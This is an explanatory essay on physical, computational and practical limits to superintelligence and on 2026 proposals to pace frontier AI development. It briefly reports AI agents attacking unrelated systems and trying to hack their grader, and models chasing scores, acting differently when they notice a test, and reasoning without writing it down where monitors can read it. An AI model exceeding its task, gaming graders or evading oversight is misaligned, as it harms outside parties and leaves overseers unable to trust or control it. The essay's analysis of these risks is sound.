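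The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the language determines how long each program is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can behave very badly if the language is unsuitable. In one example, AIXI starts out almost certain that it will never get another reward if it departs from some fixed rule of behaviour, however foolish. As long as the rule brings tolerable rewards, AIXI follows it and never gets the evidence that would correct this belief. This AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is calculated with a different language.

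The languages in these proofs are contrived, but nobody has found one that everyone accepts as natural. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also points out that making the agent explore more can help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the preference for simple explanations, which the whole definition depends on. The theory is therefore a better reason to expect that intelligence can go well beyond human level than to trust any exact ranking of agents.

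### Problems that are impossible or take too long

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program H could do this, a programmer could write a second program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. The second program would run forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop otherwise, so H would be wrong in either case. A superintelligence therefore can't have a method that finds every infinite loop in every piece of software, though it could still determine whether a great many particular programs stop.

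Other problems can be solved by a known method, but the method takes too long. In 3-SAT, there is a set of switches and a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three switches to be in a given position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. With 100 switches there are about 10^30 settings, and a machine that checked 10^18 a second would need 40,000 years to try them all. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same time.

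Clever methods can avoid most of this work in many cases, but computer scientists widely assumed that the worst cases of 3-SAT always take exponential time, an assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. AI disproved it in October 2026. OpenAI announced a faster algorithm on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day.

OpenAI's new algorithm has no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it still tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. The result also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities. The best general methods still take roughly 2^n steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

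The larger question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly also has a quick method for finding them. If not, no computer will be able to solve large enough cases of some easily checked problems. In October, Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of OpenAI's 372 results brought an answer closer. Less than seven weeks later, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the conjecture that P and NP differ. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. P versus NP was still open on 24 November, and Aaronson was 96% confident that the two differ.

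Some limits of this kind are theorems. For example, perfect play in chess on larger and larger boards, without the fifty-move rule, provably takes exponential time. Others are only conjectures, and AI has now overturned one. Even the proven limits apply to the worst cases, which may be rare in practice. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a circuit board and proved that it was the shortest.

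### Weather, heat and the speed of light

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation with the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small errors in today's measurements grow until they ruin the forecast.

More intelligence can make better use of weather measurements, but it can't supply missing ones. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend it by 3.3 doublings, or less than a week. In practice the gain is smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds double within hours. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics were useful for about ten days, and that a tenfold cut in the initial errors would extend this by up to five days.

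How far ahead weather can be forecast is uncertain. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported in 2025 that an AI weather model could stay accurate for more than 30 days if they adjusted its starting conditions. But they chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a real forecaster can't do, and small errors may grow more slowly in the AI model than in the real atmosphere.

Physics also sets a minimum energy for computation. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At about room temperature (300 kelvin), this is

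1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts for 2 × 10^15 operations a second, or 3.5 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is about 120 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation erases many bits, however, and if it erases a thousand, the chip uses about 120,000 times the minimum. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, chips would take 34 years to reach the minimum.

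Ordinary transistors will probably reach their own efficiency limit before they reach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that transistors could become about 200 times more energy-efficient than those in chips at the time. In theory, "reversible" computers could avoid Landauer's limit by erasing almost no information, but nobody has built a competitive one.

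Landauer's limit also allows far more computation per watt than the human brain performs. A machine that ran at the limit on the brain's 20 watts and erased a thousand bits per operation could do 7 × 10^18 operations a second. That is 7,000 times Carlsmith's estimate of what is probably enough to match the brain.

The speed of light limits how large a fast-thinking machine can be. Light travels 15 centimetres in one cycle of a two-gigahertz chip. A signal travelling along the Earth's surface takes at least 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side, so the two ends of a planet-sized machine could exchange a message and a reply only about seven times a second. Such a machine would have to be divided into many groups that work separately and send each other summaries, much like a large organisation.

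### Forecasting and persuasion

Chance may also limit ability in human affairs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that some tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people are already close to it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

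The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the available evidence makes an event 70% likely. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

If the available evidence gives an event a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and one who says 60% does only slightly worse, at 0.22. Greater intelligence cannot bring the expected error below 0.21 with the same evidence. A system that reads more documents or notices a neglected pattern has more evidence to work with, which lowers the minimum error. Nobody knows how low that minimum could go for elections or wars.

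In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported average errors of 0.081 for its best human forecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, and projected that models would catch up in about a year. That wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than people at forecasting.

The evidence on persuasion counts somewhat against them. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to steer their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more successful than humans who were paid a bonus for persuading, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz-takers money. But the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, the stakes were small, and the quiz-takers didn't know they were acting against their interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, treats both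 predictions as already false or soon to be.

### Experiments that take time

Perfect reasoning can still lead to a bad choice when information is missing. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says yes, but the stranger has planned from the start to shoot the player for that answer. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

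Researchers usually get missing information from experiments, many of which run at a fixed pace. A trial of the weight-loss drug semaglutide followed 17,604 people with heart disease for more than three years on average. In that time, 6.5% of those on the drug and 8.0% of the others died of heart disease or had a heart attack or stroke. Faster thinking wouldn't have made the heart attacks happen sooner. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced chip factory, so engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change.

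Amdahl's law applies here too, so a project that is 80% thinking and 20% experiments becomes only five times faster if the thinking is instant. The gain is much smaller for some projects. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so instant design would have saved at most two days.

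A better reasoner can also need fewer experiments, by choosing more informative ones and avoiding dead ends. The table shows how many times faster a project becomes if thinking takes no time.

| Share of the project that was thinking | Same experiments | Half the experiment time | A tenth of the experiment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 20× |
| 80% | 5× | 10× | 50× |
| 95% | 20× | 40× | 200× |

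Early-stage drug research provides good evidence for such savings. Aarti Krishnan and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that they had used AI to generate more than 36 million possible antibiotics. They made only 24, and seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory. The company Chai Discovery reported the same year that about 16% of its AI-designed antibodies attached to their targets, compared with less than 0.1% for earlier computer methods. At those rates, a laboratory would expect to test about six designs per success instead of more than a thousand.

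AI can also pick problems where part of the testing is already done. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 system by Gottweis and colleagues that runs tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Doctors already know a lot about the safety of an existing drug, so a new use may need fewer trials.

The later stages of drug development have not sped up in the same way. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib, in about 18 months. The first people took it in November 2021, and the results published in 2025 came from a mid-stage trial with 71 patients.

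About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, but each drug would take as long as before to reach patients. To shorten that time, researchers need earlier signs of whether a drug works, or simulations good enough to replace part of a trial. Genewein and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate new organisms accurately over long periods.

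The risk of harm also limits how fast experiments can proceed. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned from its own games within hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. The cars also improve by driving and learning from the results, but developers could expand each round of tests only as far as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of experiments on economic policy, which societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale up quickly.

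### The pace of people and organisations

An invention changes little until people use it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology, so the limit they describe is on AI's effects, not its ability. An AI system could be better than any doctor at choosing treatments while hospitals still lacked the records, insurance rules and staff training to use it.

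Slow experiments delay the use of a new drug, and they also keep AI from learning things that only a trial can reveal.

The main historical evidence for slow adoption comes from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economist Paul David's finding that American productivity figures showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers.

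AI may spread faster, because a company can start using a new model on the day of its release without rebuilding anything. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue suggests that many already do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people with access to a model still need time to change how they work and to learn what can go wrong. This reply is weaker for work that depends little on other people. For example, if an AI were able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it could do so without mathematicians first reorganising their departments.

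Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as changeable. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who point to slow clinical trials and end the discussion there. They think the next step is to ask what prevents more testing by computer and how regulators could work differently.

The Covid-19 vaccines show how much vaccine development can be sped up. It usually takes years, but manufacturers overlapped stages that they normally run one after another and began production before they knew the results. Governments took on much of the financial risk. The 30,000-person trial of Moderna's vaccine also produced results quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would not have that advantage.

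## Deliberate limits on the pace of development

Companies and governments can also slow AI development on purpose. Quartz reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted a way for leading developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. By December, senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed specific limits.

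### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

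Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, as some banks do with regulators. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. They would need government support, because competitors that agree to hold back can break competition law. Finally, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

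Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines a possible US law. Its most novel element is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a significantly better model, during which the company could not use that model to improve future ones. Anthropic had new internal models in August, September and November, so this wait would keep its AI researchers one or two versions behind. Anthropic is now trying a 14-day version and has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

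Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much these steps would delay AI progress. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, presumably because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime.

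These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. A company could make a series of small upgrades and argue that none was significant.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the driver should stop rather than slow down a little. Even if six more generations of Claude were each delayed by 14 days, the delays would total only twelve weeks.

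### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a minimum pretraining loss and not train models below it until they can monitor AI much better. Developers currently check a model partly by having another model read its written reasoning. This check gets weaker as pretraining improves, because models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down. One milestone for lifting the first limit could be a monitoring method that replaces this check.

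Pachocki has not set a value for the limit, though the range in his forecast, 0.68 to 0.70, is an obvious candidate. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November. At the rate of decline METR measured after February, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. A limit in that range would therefore affect OpenAI early in 2027.

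According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. They did not propose an outside body to verify such pauses.

A single loss limit is hard to apply to different companies because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code and split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 330, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.76. That gap is as large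 as OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that began solving open problems in mathematics.

An evaluator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. The companies would still have to agree on the text, since a sample of code would favour a company that trains mostly on code.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures but sees three problems with using them as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

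The second is that developers can easily make their loss look worse than it should. 机器之心 lists several ways, such as lowering the learning rate differently at the end of training or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to make the finished product worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To get a lower score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

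Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Developers would probably give a smaller pretrained model much more reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed score can teach the model a habit of chasing scores. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's automated tests of four recent models, where misbehaviour scores (lower is better) fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

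This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the test. Comparing four models from one company can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the models also differ in other ways. Kaplan also accepts that stronger pretraining makes hidden reasoning easier, but expects monitoring models to improve as well. A fairer test would train two models to the same final ability, one mostly through pretraining and the other mostly through reinforcement learning, and compare how often each misbehaves and how often monitors catch it.

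Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- the finished model's score on a capability index
- tests of whether the model can evade its monitors
- the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check these figures, including for unreleased models.

### Which parts of progress a limit can reach

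Governments can observe hardware fairly easily, because a gigawatt data centre is visible from space and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But at the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, hardware accounts for only about 55% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency gains account for the rest, so progress could continue at up to 45% of its present pace if everyone stopped adding chips. This upper limit rises to 64% if efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Both figures would be lower if researchers need ever more chips to find new methods.

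A limit on the size of training runs also weakens as training becomes more efficient. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a limit has to fall by two-thirds each year just to hold effective compute steady. After two years, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 10^25, the threshold Anthropic has been asking for since June.

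Smaller runs are also easier to hide. About 2,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed could do 10^25 operations in three months while drawing only around 2 megawatts.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's computation used to make AI more capable. Each company would log the kind of work and the chip-hours used for every job on its chips, and auditors would check the logs. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses 51% of its computation to serve customers. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but further checks could keep the error to about 6%.

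This kind of limit also slows the search for better algorithms. If research output is √(K × L), where K is computation and L is labour, cutting research computation from 66% to 20% reduces output by 45%. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips, and if the limit cuts their labour by the same factor, output falls by 70%. The limit therefore slows research more as AI does more of it.

| Limit on | What it can slow | What it misses |
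|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Very large runs | Better algorithms and data |
| Pretraining loss | Pretraining gains from any source | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
| Capability index score | Gains from any stage of training | Abilities the benchmarks don't cover |
| Use of new models in research | The loop in which AI improves AI | Research by people and older models |
| Computation for research | Experiments and AI researchers | Ideas that need little testing, and hidden chips |

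None of the listed limits stops researchers from thinking of improvements. If a pause covered only large training runs, developers could save up improvements and use them all afterwards, so the pause might end in a jump in capabilities. That may already have happened by accident at OpenAI, if its models' loss fell so fast in 2026 because of a two-year backlog of improvements.

### Competition and the cost of delay

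Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies find it hard to slow down alone. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the rest. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay show that companies will take small steps alone. Investors don't seem to have minded the latest of these steps. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's second essay. However, they had fallen below their offering price the week before. A year's delay would be much harder for a company with about $895 billion of spending commitments.

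Critics also question the companies' motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering days before its June proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a limit on every company could help it stay there. This is a reason to want outside control of the limits, but it doesn't make the risks smaller.

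Outside evaluators are meant to solve part of this problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. In METR's work at Anthropic, for example, the company dropped the planned check of how it divided its computing power, the figure Dean and Larsen's limit depends on.

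Competition between states is harder to restrain. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause now and try to negotiate an international agreement. On the cybersecurity index discussed earlier, the lead is only six or seven months. Slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers somewhat, because the Chinese developers learn from American models and published methods.

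Delay could also mean that people die of diseases AI would have helped cure. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives on average than were lost if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. This calculation leaves out future generations and every benefit other than longer lives, and nobody can estimate well how many deaths AI would prevent or how much delay would reduce the risk. Where clinical trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI would also postpone cures by less than a year.

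### Governments and public opinion

Most governments that have taken a position prefer oversight to a fixed limit on speed. In the United States, leading developers agreed to set safety standards under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to a statement by Altman quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The White House has also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Congress has not passed a law like the one Amodei outlines, which would let states set stricter rules and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both provisions. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which could change a bill's prospects.

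Governments have found it easier to agree on the danger than on what to do about it. At a British-hosted summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it set no limit on computation or ability. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions to Amodei's call in September 2026.

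Many voters are uneasy about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

These figures don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace, or how many would base their vote on the issue. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tend to be more nervous. Governments negotiating a common limit would therefore face different pressures at home.

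A serious accident could change this quickly, as the attack by AI agents did for Amodei. Without one, negotiations may be too slow. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and an international agreement could easily take longer.
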